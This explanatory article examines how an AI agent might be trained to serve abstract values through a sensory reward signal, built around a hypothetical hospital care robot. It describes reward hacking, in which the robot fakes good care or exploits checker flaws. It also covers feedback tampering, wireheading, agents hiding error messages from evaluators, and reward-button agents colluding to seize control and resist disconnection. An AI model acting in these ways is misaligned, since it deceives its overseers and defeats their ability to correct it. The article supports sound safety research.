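# Grounding an Abstract Value in a Fixed Sensory Reward Signal

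## Sensory rewards and the values they stand for

Grounding an abstract value in a sensory reward signal is a proposed way to train an artificial agent to serve something that no sensor can detect, such as honesty or a person's wellbeing. The designer builds an agent that finds a simple input rewarding, perhaps a taste or the press of a button, and someone supplies that input only when the agent has served the value. If this works, the agent learns to serve the value because that is how it gets the input. Training a dog with biscuits is a version of the same idea. The approach interests AI safety researchers because engineers know how to make a machine respond to a button, but nobody knows how to build a detector for honesty.

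A hypothetical robot on a hospital ward carries water, helps patients out of bed and reminds them to take their pills. A nurse presses the single button on a handset whenever she judges that a patient is well. Each press sends the robot an electrical pulse, which a fixed part of its machinery turns into reward.

The pulse is the *sensory reward signal*, or simply the signal, which is an input that a fixed mechanism turns into reward without understanding the world. The patient's wellbeing is the *target value*, the abstract thing that the designer wants the robot to serve. The nurse is the *supplier*, who delivers the signal when the robot has served the target value. An institution or a natural process can also be a supplier. For example, a tree whose fruit sweetens as it ripens supplies sweetness to whatever eats the fruit. *Grounding* means tying the target value to the signal so that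 learning from the signal leads the agent to serve the value. In the hospital, this tie depends entirely on the nurse's judgement, because the mechanism that receives the pulse does not represent patients.

### Learning from reward

The robot learns by reinforcement learning. Barto explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that the word "reinforcement" comes from animal psychology, where it means an event that follows a response and makes the animal more likely to repeat it. In computing, an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and acts again in the new situation that results, adjusting its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can over time. Barto stresses that the reward is only a measure of how well the agent did, with no information about what would have been better or which of its many earlier actions earned the reward. When the nurse presses the button at noon, the robot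 has to work out whether the water, the pills or the walk down the corridor made the difference, or whether the patient would have been fine anyway.

Three terms describe what goes on inside such a learner. The *reward function* is the rule that turns what happens into a reward number during learning. The robot's rule gives 1 for a pulse and 0 otherwise. The *value function* is the agent's learned estimate of the reward still to come from a given situation. Despite its name, it has no built-in connection with the target value. Filling a water jug earns the robot nothing at that moment, but a full jug can still have a high value if button presses tend to follow. The *world-model* is the agent's learned picture of how the world works, including its concepts. The robot's might come to contain beds, falls, medicines, nurses and the handset.

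A common method for learning the value function is the temporal-difference update. At each step the agent computes an error:

error = reward + value of the next state − value of the current state

It then moves the value of the current state by some fraction of that error. Barto gives the general form, which also shrinks the value of the next state by a discount factor, so that distant rewards count for less. The example below leaves out the discount.

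Suppose a sound always comes just before food. This example, with rounder numbers, follows one that van Swieten and Bogacz (2020) use to explain the formula in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia*. Food gives a reward of 1. The sound starts with a value of 0, and the animal corrects half of each error. To keep the example short, only the sound's value changes, and the value of the quiet moment before it stays at 0.

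On the first trial, the sound produces no error (0 + 0 − 0 = 0). The food then arrives, and no reward follows it, so the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 and the value of the sound rises by half of that, to 0.5. On the second trial, the sound produces an error of 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, because the animal goes from expecting nothing to expecting a reward. The food now produces an error of only 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5.

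| Trial | Error when the sound starts | Error when the food arrives | Value of the sound afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.9375 |
| After many | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The surprise has moved from the food to the sound. If the experimenter now withholds the food, the error when the food was due is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and the value of the sound drops back to 0.5.

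Something close to this happens in animal brains. *The Dopamine Prediction Error*, an article on models of reward learning, describes how dopamine neurons in the midbrain first fire when an unexpected drop of juice arrives, and after repeated pairings fire at the light or tone that predicts the juice. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (Hennig, Burrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that bursts of dopamine drive the animal's response to the cue as well as its learning, so the match is not complete.

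### Primary and secondary reinforcers

Food is a *primary reinforcer* because evolution made it rewarding to the animal. The sound is a *secondary reinforcer*, which has become rewarding because it predicts the food. Money is the usual human example. These associations can also form chains. Ivan Pavlov described a dog that had learned to salivate at the sound of a metronome because food followed it. His assistant then showed the dog a black square just before starting the metronome, without giving it any food, and within ten trials the dog salivated at the square alone.

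The pulse is the care robot's primary reward. Anything that reliably comes before a pulse can become a secondary reward, and the designer hopes that a patient's well-being will become one. Grounding must achieve at least this, and the learning rule makes it difficult in two ways.

Secondary reinforcers fade when the primary reward stops coming. If the metronome keeps ticking and food never comes, the dog stops responding to the metronome and, in time, to the black square. For the same reason, a robot that goes on learning after the nurse has stopped pressing would gradually lower the value it puts on patients being well.

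Predictors also compete. The error in the formula depends on everything the learner already expects, so once one cue fully predicts the reward, there is no error left to teach the learner about another. Psychologists call this blocking. Suppose the nurse always smiles before she presses. A robot that has learned to expect the press from the smile will learn little about a sign of health that appears at the same moment as the smile. However, the temporal-difference rule passes value backwards from later events to earlier ones, and it predicts that a new cue will escape blocking if it starts before the old one. Experimenters later confirmed this in rabbits. This helps the designer, because patients get better before the nurse smiles about it. But the morning pill round also comes before the smile, so the rule can pass value to that too, even if the designer doesn't want it to.

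### Why the signal is simple and the target is not

It would be easier to leave the nurse out and have the robot's machinery reward wellbeing directly, but the order in which the parts develop is an obstacle.

Byrnes (2026), in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, argues that more than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, learns from scratch during life. The genome specifies circuits in the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, and these circuits send the learning part its rewards. His example is a mouse that runs from birds. A dark blob growing in the upper part of its view often means that a bird is diving, and the genome wires a detector for such blobs to a circuit for running away. The visual cortex cannot serve as the detector. It may well learn a pattern for growing dark blobs, but the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will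 hold that pattern, so the fixed part of the brain needs its own crude senses.

A fixed circuit can detect whether an animal is eating sugar, because a receptor on the tongue responds to sugar regardless of what the animal has learned. No receptor detects an increase in human flourishing. If the agent has that concept at all, it is in a world-model that the agent builds after the circuit is in place, in a form that the circuit's builder could not have foreseen. Byrnes makes the same point about debt, popularity and soy sauce. A fixed circuit has no access to any of these concepts unless some specific route carries the information to it. Researchers have suggested such routes, for instance through human labels.

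Byrnes's division of the brain is a broad hypothesis about anatomy. The argument depends only on a fixed reward circuit and concepts that develop later, so it can hold even if the details of that hypothesis are wrong. The argument would be weaker if designers could find the concept of flourishing in a trained system and connect the reward to it.

Animals face the same restriction. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield point out that a machine learning researcher writes the reward function, whereas nothing in a forest scores an animal's behaviour. The animal gets sensory observations, such as the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace, and has to work out for itself what they are worth. They call this the "reward paradox". They accept the usual reply, that evolution wrote the reward function, for hunger and fatigue, but doubt that it explains enough. A hamburger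 has the same flavours for a committed vegetarian as for a meat eater, but the vegetarian values it less. They suggest that people acquire new internal targets during life, for money or moral worth as well as for warmth and water, and find it rewarding to get closer to them. If so, some human values are less directly tied to a fixed list of pleasant sensations than the care robot's would be.

### Two neighbouring problems

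The word "grounding" already had a use in cognitive science. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad asks how the symbols in a formal system can mean anything to the system itself, when it only rearranges them according to their shapes. He compares the problem to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more characters. In his proposed solution, the system keeps analogue copies of its sensory input, such as the many outlines that horses cast on a retina, and has detectors, mostly learned, for the features that separate horses from everything else. The word "horse" then names what such a detector picks out, and the system can build further words from the ones it already has.

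Harnad's problem is about meaning, and solving it would not determine what motivates a system. The care robot could have a concept of a patient's wellbeing good enough to predict who will get worse overnight, yet give it no weight when choosing what to do. Grounding a value does, however, require some success at grounding the concept, because a robot can hardly aim at patients being well if nothing in its world-model refers to patients being well.

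The other related approach is to write the value down in full, as a utility function that assigns a number to every possible state of the world. This is easy for chess. In his lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) gives a complete function that assigns 1 to a winning position, −1 to a losing one and 0 to every other. He thinks this is difficult and perhaps impossible in richer domains, since there may be infinitely many states to score. People manage without such a function. Someone can want to get out of debt, and plan for years around that goal, without ever defining debt rigorously. Grounding relies on the supplier having this ability. The nurse has to recognise wellbeing but does not have to define it, and her mistakes become part of what the robot learns from.

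### Two questions about any such tie

The signal may not track the value, because the nurse may be tired, fond of one patient, or unable to see pain that a patient hides. Small errors of this kind can do large harm, as a three-state example from Van Roy shows. In a version set on the ward, the robot spends most of its time waiting for a patient who is ready for treatment. Waiting is worth 0, and at each step there is a 1 in 100 chance that such a patient appears. Treatment is unpleasant and worth −1 per step. Recovery is worth 100, and afterwards the waiting starts again. A robot that treats patients and lets them recover earns a true total of 99 about every 102 steps, or nearly 1 per step.

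Now suppose that the nurse, who knows that treatment leads to recovery, gives a reward of 5 for each step of treatment as well as the 100 for recovery. Letting patients recover earns the robot 105 every 102 steps, still about 1 per step, while keeping one patient in treatment forever earns it 5 per step. The robot that earns the most reward therefore never finishes a treatment, and its true score is −1 per step, the worst possible on this ward. The nurse's error was to reward a means as though it were an end. How much this matters depends on circumstances such as the wait. If the wait were 15 steps instead of 100, letting patients recover would earn about 6 per step, more than endless treatment.

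The robot cares about the value, in the sense used here, if its plans aim at patients being well and it would still choose their wellbeing if it had to choose between that and the pulse. Perfectly accurate pulses don't determine whether the robot comes to care in this sense. If the nurse sends a pulse exactly when a patient is well, a robot that aims at wellbeing and a robot that aims at pulses can behave identically for years. But if the nurse leaves her handset on a trolley, the robot that aims at pulses can press the button itself, while the other has no use for it.

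## What makes a supplier reliable

The nurse on the ward can err by not pressing the button when the robot has served a patient, or by pressing it when the robot has not. Her *hit rate* is the share of good service that she rewards. Her *false-alarm rate* is the share of occasions without good service on which she presses the button. Any supplier has these two rates, including a hospital or a fruit tree. How far anyone can trust a pulse depends on both rates, on how often the robot serves its patients, and on what else the robot could do to get a pulse.

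### What one signal is worth

Suppose a nurse has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the robot serves its patients on half of 2,000 occasions. She presses on 950 of the 1,000 occasions when it does and on 50 of the 1,000 when it doesn't. Of her 1,000 presses, 950 are correct, so a pulse gives 95% confidence that the robot served the patient.

Now suppose the robot serves its patients well on only 5% of the 2,000 occasions. The nurse presses on 95 of the 100 occasions with good service and on 95 of the 1,900 without it. A pulse now gives only 50% confidence that the service was good, although the nurse judges as well as before. A robot is likely to be in this position at the start of its training, when good service is still rare.

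A second check can restore the lost confidence. Suppose the robot gets a pulse only if a blood test confirms the nurse's press, and the test has the same two rates as the nurse but errs independently of her. It confirms about 90 of the 95 correct presses and about 5 of the 95 false alarms, which brings confidence back to 95%. An animal's gut, which responds to sugar after the tongue tastes it, is a second check of this kind. A second nurse may add much less. If the same cheerful patients fool both nurses, the second confirms all the false alarms and confidence stays at 50%. If she confirms only half of them, it rises to about 66%.

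Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how many blind spots AI judges share. Nine language models from seven model families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority opinion of 100 people served as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes:

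effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which was 0.391. The nine judges were therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar judges could be equivalent to more than about 2.6. Human readers also disagreed on some of the pairs, so a few of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

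### Learning from many signals

A robot learns from thousands of pulses, so random errors partly cancel out. A supplier's reliability then depends on its hit rate minus its false-alarm rate, which statisticians call J. The nurse's J is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, whether good service is common or rare.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses a language model that learns from a checker with random errors. The outcome depends on J, the share of right answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If J is above zero, wrong answers disappear and the errors mostly just slow learning. If J is zero, the learner drifts, and if J is negative, wrong answers become dominant. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that most experiments with random errors fit this theory in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of the automatic checkers that reward language models. In one experiment they describe,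 Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, which leaves a J of only 0.2. The model's score on a mathematics test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were reversed. The theory has exceptions, though. A different model collapsed when the experimenters reversed 30% of the rewards, even though J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

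### An agent that chooses its actions

Random errors happen whatever the robot does, but a robot that chooses its actions can also look for errors that favour it. For example, it might fake good care by propping up a sick patient and combing his hair just before the nurse comes in. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that honest service takes effort worth 0.30 of a pulse and faking takes effort worth 0.05. Honest service then yields a net 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65 of a pulse on average. A fake that brings a pulse with probability p yields p − 0.05, so it beats honest service when p is above 0.70.

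The robot can exploit the nurse even though her false-alarm rate is only 5%, because that rate is an average over everything the robot might try, and the robot can repeat whatever works best. The average fake has a net reward of 0.05 − 0.05 = 0, so it gains the robot nothing. But suppose that one fake in a hundred fools the nurse 75% of the time and the others fool her a little over 4% of the time, which keeps the average at 5%. A robot that has tried 10 different fakes has about a 10% chance of having found one that fools her 75% of the time. Even if the nurse gets no worse at detecting fakes, that chance rises to 63% after 100 fakes and over 99% after 500.

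*Gaming* means getting the signal without serving the target value, and it doesn't require a plan to deceive anyone. The learning rule raises the value of whatever tends to come before a pulse, including combed hair. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), an analysis of AI agents that write software, also argues that gaming doesn't require intent to deceive, and adds that these agents can try things orders of magnitude faster than people.

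This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that most measures of success stop being good measures when someone uses them as targets (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*). In the example, the 5% described the mix of things the robot did before it had learned much from the pulses. As the robot learns, the fakes that work make up more of that mix.

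Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, produced this effect on purpose. They trained small language models to add and subtract decimals, with a checker that rewarded correct answers. They planted a flaw that made the checker also reward any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "python", a model learned to write computer code followed by a made-up result. It then got 0.6% of the sums right, against 85.6% after training with an accurate checker. The word "Certainly" did less harm, because a model can open with it and still do the sum, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the flaw worked only half the time, the models did not exploit it. Effort did not reduce these models' reward, so the 70% threshold does not carry over, but here too the models adopted a trick only if it earned enough reward compared with doing the task properly.

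Learners do not exploit every flaw. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes training on ordinary software tests that let some faulty programs through. Close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, yet the share of false alarms did not grow during training. Gupta and Joshi conclude from the whole literature that harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the learner can find an error and reproduce it. An error rate measured before training can therefore be misleading. They cite a checker without an answer key that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker systems but only 17% of those from stronger ones.

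As the repertoire grows, the supplier also has more to check. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt an economic model of employees whose employer can measure only some of their tasks. Their agent divides limited effort among many qualities of its work. Its incentives come partly from the true goal and partly from its evaluation. The evaluation adds no incentive to work on unchecked qualities, so the agent puts too little effort into them.

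They then count one quality for each tool the agent can use and one for each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, an agent with 5 tools has 15 qualities to check and an agent with 40 tools has 820. Three checks per tool would cover all 15 qualities for the first agent, but only 120, or about 15%, for the second. As the number of tools grows, the share checked falls towards zero if the number of checks grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

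One objection is that an evaluator could judge the end result. Wang and Huang reply that a single overall score can steer the agent in only one direction. This reply is too strong, because a score that tracked the target value exactly would leave out nothing that matters. The nurse has trouble because her overall impression of a patient doesn't track that value exactly.

### Four conditions

A pulse normally reaches the robot in three steps. Something happens to the patient, the nurse forms a judgement about it, and she presses or does not press. The tie can break at any of these steps, and the robot may also find a way around them. This gives four conditions for a reliable supplier:

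- accurate judgement of whether the agent has served the value
- *exclusive supply*, meaning that the agent cannot get the signal except through the supplier
- judgement that the agent cannot sway
- follow-through, meaning that the supplier sends the signal when the agent has earned it and withholds it otherwise

The nurse has to be accurate about every kind of case that the robot can tell apart, not just on average. Suppose that one patient in fifty always hides his pain because he wants to go home. The nurse's overall rates may still look excellent, but her false-alarm rate for these patients is close to 100%. A robot that can recognise them can neglect them and still collect the pulse. Because neglect takes no effort, the robot gets more than the 0.65 it would get from honest service.

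A supplier can lose exclusive control of the reward even when nobody takes it deliberately. Everitt and colleagues imagine a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The robot has no reward button and did not set out to break anything, but the water now provides reward regardless of how the robot behaves. If the maximum reward is 1 and reaching the shower subtracts 0.05, the robot earns 0.95 there. The designer has to rule out such accidents as well as *wireheading*, in which a robot deliberately interferes with its own reward mechanism.

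The condition on swaying the supplier cannot ban all influence, because a robot that could not affect the nurse's judgement at all could not earn any pulses. Such a ban would forbid flattery, but it would also stop the robot from improving her judgement by truthfully telling her that a patient slept badly and is hiding pain. Requiring truthfulness is not sufficient either, because a robot that reports every good night and no bad ones never says anything false, yet it makes her press for patients who are not well. A better test is how the influence changes her two rates. If it raises her false-alarm rate, the robot is gaining pulses by influencing the nurse instead of helping the patient, which is *feedback tampering*.

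Wang and Huang conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent will start to undermine its own evaluation. Each extra unit of effort improves its work by less than the last, so at some point it gains more by making the work harder to assess. Beyond that point, a more capable agent could leave the people it serves worse off. One step of the proof remains open, and the argument assumes that evaluation never becomes more complete as the agent grows more capable.

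A supplier is most likely to break a promise when the reward is due after the work is finished. Suppose the nurse promises the robot a long run of pulses for seeing a patient through a serious illness. Once the patient has gone home, she gains nothing by delivering the pulses, and she has other patients to see. Tokens have the same weakness, since they are worth something only while someone redeems them.

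Poor follow-through also makes gaming more attractive. If the nurse presses on only 60% of the occasions when she means to, her hit rate falls from 95% to 57%, and honest service yields 0.57 − 0.30 = 0.27. Faking is then better than honest service if it brings a pulse more than 32% of the time. A fake that fools her on 60% of attempts used to be the worse option, but it is now the better one because it brings a pulse on 36% of attempts.

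### When some of the rewards are false

Everitt and colleagues model how well an ideal learner could cope with a supplier that fails some of these conditions. Their world consists of separate states, each with a true reward between 0 and 1. The agent sees only the observed reward, which in some states has been corrupted on its way to the agent. The shower is one such state, because its true reward is low but the agent observes 1. The agent's *regret* is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knew from the start which world it was in.

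If any corruption is possible, no agent can be guaranteed to do well. Every world has a mirror world in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption exactly cancels the change in the rewards the agent observes. Because the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, it behaves the same way in both. Its average true rewards in the two worlds therefore add up to 1, so the worst-case regret of any agent is at least half that of the worst possible agent. This result is a reason to specify exactly how a supplier can go wrong.

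Everitt and colleagues next make the problem easier by assuming that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can go to any state and stay there, and that high rewards are common. Even so, they construct a set of possible worlds in which an ordinary reward-seeking agent's worst-case average regret is 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. If 100 states might be corrupt and two of them are, the regret is 0.99 out of a possible 1. For almost any starting beliefs, an agent that treats the reward only as evidence about the true reward does equally badly. A worst case need not be typical, but the agent doesn't need bad luck to end up in the corrupt state, because the false reward draws it there.

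An agent that learns a state's reward only by being in that state has no other report to check it against. Suppose there are two rooms, and at most one of them gives false reports. The agent observes a reward of 0 in the first room and 1 in the second, so the true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. Now suppose each room also reports the other's reward. If both rooms report 0 for the first and 1 for the second, the agent knows that these are the true rewards, because any other answer would require both rooms to be giving false reports.

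Everitt and colleagues call this richer arrangement *decoupled* feedback. Let q be the largest number of states that could be corrupt. They prove that the agent can learn all the true rewards in a finite expected time if it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. Its average regret then shrinks to zero. If at most two states could be corrupt, five reports are enough, because at least three of them must be right. A supervisor who reviews the robot's work back in the laboratory could provide the safe state. Stories about good and bad conduct could provide the many reports, since the robot can hear them almost anywhere.

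The proof assumes that errors depend on where the agent is when it gets a report, not on what the report is about. Errors caused by water in a sensor fit that assumption, but those of a nurse who is fond of one patient do not, because she will overrate him whichever room the report comes from. A majority vote fails in the same way if the voters tend to make the same mistakes. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

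Where richer feedback is not available, the agent can settle for a reward below the maximum. Everitt and colleagues analyse *quantilisation*, in which the agent picks at random from the states whose observed reward is above some threshold. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, its average regret is at most about 0.06. At 1%, the bound is 0.19. These bounds assume the same easy world as before, where high rewards are plentiful and the agent can stay where it is. The method works because a reward can remain a fair measure as long as the agent does not pursue it too hard.

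### Signals that are only correlated with the value

Most suppliers send signals that roughly rise and fall with the value in ordinary circumstances, with errors that aren't confined to a few identifiable places. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) formalizes this relationship using a *base policy*, which is some familiar way of behaving. A reward is a correlated proxy if it correlates positively (r > 0) with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy does.

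In one of their examples, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic on a simulated motorway. The true aim is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed. Among ordinary drivers, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys. Cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the slip road, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars behind them never joined it. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a slip road indefinitely, so no one could have predicted this from the original correlation.

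Laidlaw and colleagues prove a limit on how badly things can go:

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy − √(1 − r²) × D) / r

The formula measures both gains in standard deviations under the base policy. D measures how far the agent's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. To calculate it, one divides how often the agent now reaches each situation and takes each action there by how often the base policy did, averages this ratio over the agent's new behaviour, subtracts 1 and takes the square root. Suppose r is 0.8 and the agent has raised the proxy by 1. If D is 1.2, the true reward has risen by at least (1 − 0.6 × 1.2) / 0.8 = 0.35. If D is 2, the formula gives −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. The theorem applies only if the agent does nothing that the base policy would never do.

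The theorem suggests training an agent on the proxy minus a penalty for straying. Laidlaw and colleagues tried this with a simulated insulin controller, whose true reward reflects the patient's health and whose proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin. Scores closer to zero are better.

| How the controller learned | True score, in thousands |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −599.0 |
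| Proxy with a penalty on unusual doses | −74.8 |
| Proxy with a penalty on unusual situations and doses together | −47.6 |
| True reward | −43.4 |

The penalty on doses alone was of little use, because slightly smaller doses, each unremarkable, added up to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Likewise, checking that each of the care robot's actions looks normal would not be enough. Someone would also have to check how those actions affect the patients' condition.

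A supplier's record is evidence of its reliability only in the circumstances the record covers. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) lists five things that can change: where the agent starts, what it can observe, how its actions are carried out, how the world responds, and how the reward works. In the benchmarks and experiments covered, no learning method did best under all the changes. A nurse who judged well on the day shift might judge poorly at night, even if that nurse had also judged well with new patients.

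### Suppliers who see only part of what happened

Sometimes a supplier values the right thing but is mistaken about what the agent did. In an early experiment with human feedback, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched on video, and some approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to treat such approval as a judgment of what the evaluator believed had happened. If an evaluator approves because she thinks the hand has grasped the ball, her approval is good evidence that grasping is valuable.

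In this model, the evaluator cares about a list of features. Her score for a piece of behaviour is the sum, over all features, of how strongly she believes each is present times how much she likes it. The true score instead uses how strongly each feature is really present. If the designer knows what the evaluator believes in each case, he can work out her likes and dislikes from her scores, then apply them to what actually happened.

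In one of their examples, a reviewer of computer code misses a security flaw and gives the code a score of 1 because it seems to work. If she never notices a security flaw in anything she reviews, the designer can't tell from her scores how much she minds flaws, or even whether she likes them. But suppose she notices the flaw in a second piece of code, which is otherwise the same, and gives it −4. A flaw must then be worth −5 to her, so the designer can correct her score for the first piece to −4, even though she still hasn't noticed the flaw there. Lang and Forré prove that this kind of ambiguity disappears whenever weighted combinations of the evaluator's beliefs about the cases she sees can reproduce the true features of every possible case.

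The result depends on the designer knowing which features the evaluator cares about and what she believes in each case. The evaluator must also be able to put an exact number on her approval. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), which uses an earlier version of the model, shows how much her beliefs can matter with an example of a software agent that can suppress its own error messages. An evaluator who sees an empty log has to guess whether nothing went wrong or the agent hid an error, and the meaning of her feedback depends on that guess.

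Lang and Forré relax the requirement that the designer know the evaluator exactly. The designer can use a broader model of the evaluator, as long as it can represent every combination of values and scores that the true model allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal representations of large AI models, which may already contain most of the concepts people use to judge behaviour, but their paper does not test this.

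## Rewards handed out by people

So far the nurse has used the button to teach, in the hope that the robot will come to value its patients' wellbeing. She could also use it as an incentive, letting the robot want the press itself, telling it what she wants done, and pressing once it has done the work. The robot would have less to learn, since it need not care about patients at all, but the nurse would have to keep honest service the best available way to get a press for as long as the robot is running.

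### The reward button

In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes (2025) examines the simplest version, in which a programmer wires the reward function to a physical button on a wall. The agent is a hypothetical future system with general intelligence that plans with its world-model and judges its plans with its value function. Someone tells it in ordinary language what it must do to earn a button press.

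For this to work, the agent has to want the button press, and Byrnes describes how to make that happen. The agent must experience a few presses, because hearing about a button doesn't change its value function, just as people get addicted to a drug by taking it rather than by learning that it exists. Any other source of reward, such as built-in curiosity, must be weak by comparison. The safest approach is to switch off the other sources and reset the value function to zero beforehand. The agent must also see each press, perhaps on a video feed, so that the press can become a secondary reward. All this should happen after the agent has learned a lot about the world. The people in charge must also build a record of pressing the button when they said they would.

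Byrnes thinks it is hard in general to control what a learner ends up wanting, but he regards the button as an easy case. A press is conspicuous and comes immediately before the reward, whereas a wish to be helpful has no such event to attach to. He also doesn't expect the agent to need many presses. The game-playing program AlphaZero needed millions of rewards to get good at Go, but a person who has eaten one delicious meal at a restaurant can plan a return visit, including booking a table and working out the buses. The agent would likewise do its assigned work as a means to getting the button pressed, which Byrnes compares to climbing the stairs to fetch a sweater without being particularly fond of stairs.

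Byrnes's main example shows how little the person supplying the reward may have to judge. That person gives the agent a bank account holding $100,000 and promises to press the reward button if he can later withdraw $1 billion from it. After the withdrawal, he will spend a year looking for law-breaking or other foul play before pressing the button. He alone decides what counts as foul play, so the agent should ask beforehand if it is unsure. He doesn't need to understand how the agent made the money. Lawyers and accountants can do the checking, and the year gives the police and the public time to notice anything they miss. Byrnes concedes that an agent able to earn a billion dollars by itself could probably also get around its overseer, and he suggests making a successful app as a more modest task.

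The delay makes the supplier more accurate, but it also limits which agents will accept the offer. Suppose an agent values a reward 1% less for each day it has to wait. A press a year away is then worth less than 3% of a press today, so the agent would hardly work for it. The offer appeals only to an agent that cares about distant presses, and such an agent also has reason to plan how to secure presses many years ahead.

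For some work, a year of checking would not be enough. Byrnes considers asking the agent for a better method of aligning AI and pressing its reward button if people like the result. Experts already disagree about which methods would work, so the agent could earn the reward with a plan that is convincing but wrong. Two copies of the agent could argue for and against the plan, and people could reward the more persuasive one. But both copies would gain more by working together to take control of the buttons, and Byrnes expects them to try. He thinks an agent would find it easier to get around the whole arrangement than to solve the alignment problem and explain the solution to a person.

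This is why Byrnes calls reward button alignment a "terrible plan". He assumes that the agent can get button presses only from a supplier it cannot influence, and relies on physical security and cybersecurity to ensure this. But the plan gives the agent a motive to defeat both, because an agent that wants only button presses will want to control the button and stop anyone who might disconnect it. Security can hold the agent back for a time, but Byrnes expects the agent to overcome it as its abilities grow. He analyses the plan anyway because he thinks people will be tempted to try it, and because it might serve as one stage of a longer plan.

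### Whether the wish for presses would last

A commenter on Byrnes's essay doubted that the agent would keep wanting the press. People addicted to a drug often want to stop wanting it or to find a better one. An agent that became more intelligent might likewise treat its wish for presses as foreign to its other goals and get rid of it. Or the wish might spread to something odd, such as the internal state that a press produces.

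Byrnes replies that addicts want to stop because they have many other drives, and that his set-up removes those competing drives. He compares the agent to a person with depression who no longer enjoys music, friends or curiosity. If one thing still appealed strongly to such a person, nothing would compete with it. As for better drugs, an agent that went after other red buttons would get no reward from them and, because it never stops learning, would soon learn that only the real button brings reward.

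The reply is persuasive about an agent that can try things and be disappointed, but weaker about one whose mistake is permanent. An agent that rewrote its own goals, or that avoided the button as some people avoid addictive drugs, might never get the disappointing result that would correct it. Byrnes mentions both cases when he explains why nobody can predict what the agent would do if it gained power. It would choose a plan by extending what it had learned to circumstances unlike any it had met, and the learning rule would correct its values only afterwards. He can imagine it forcing people to press the button, building a machine to press it for them, or making more buttons. In each case it would still oppose people having power, since they could use it to destroy the button.

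Another commenter asked whether an agent that reflected on its values would find that it valued only the press. Knowledge and resources help to bring about presses, so they could become secondary rewards too. If the agent still valued them for their own sake after reflecting, it would also want things the supplier had never offered.

Byrnes also considers hiding the button. People could pause the agent after it sends an email, read and score the email, and restart the agent with the reward already delivered. Because the agent wouldn't see anyone press the button, it might come to find sending a good email satisfying in itself, as a hungry person finds eating. The button would then be a way to teach the agent again. Byrnes doesn't think this would make the agent safe, and he still expects the agent to look for power outside its makers' control.

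### Cryptographic reward tokens

Anyone who reaches a reward button can press it, including the agent. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, describes a reward signal that the agent could not make for itself, an idea he credits to Carl Shulman. Before creating the AI, its designers generate secret number sequences that act as keys to ciphers. They build the ciphers into the AI's motivation, so that it values receiving the keys for their own sake. The operators store these "cryptographic reward tokens" securely and hand them out at a steady rate while the AI cooperates. If it tries to seize the tokens, the operators destroy them. A fixed mechanism could recognise a token, because checking whether a key fits a cipher takes only arithmetic.

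Bostrom argues that wireheading would not help such an AI. It could make itself believe that it had received a token, but its goal is to have the token, not to believe it has one. He prefers tokens to ordinary rewards because the designers control what tokens are worth. An AI whose goals are unknown might take extreme risks for a small chance of controlling much of the universe, and no ordinary reward its operator could offer would compete with that chance.

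The designers can also arrange the payments so that rebellion has little to offer. In Bostrom's example, the AI's utility has a maximum, which can be set at 1. The first token gives it 99% of that maximum, the second gives it 99% of what remains, and so on:

0.99 + 0.0099 + 0.000099 + … = 1

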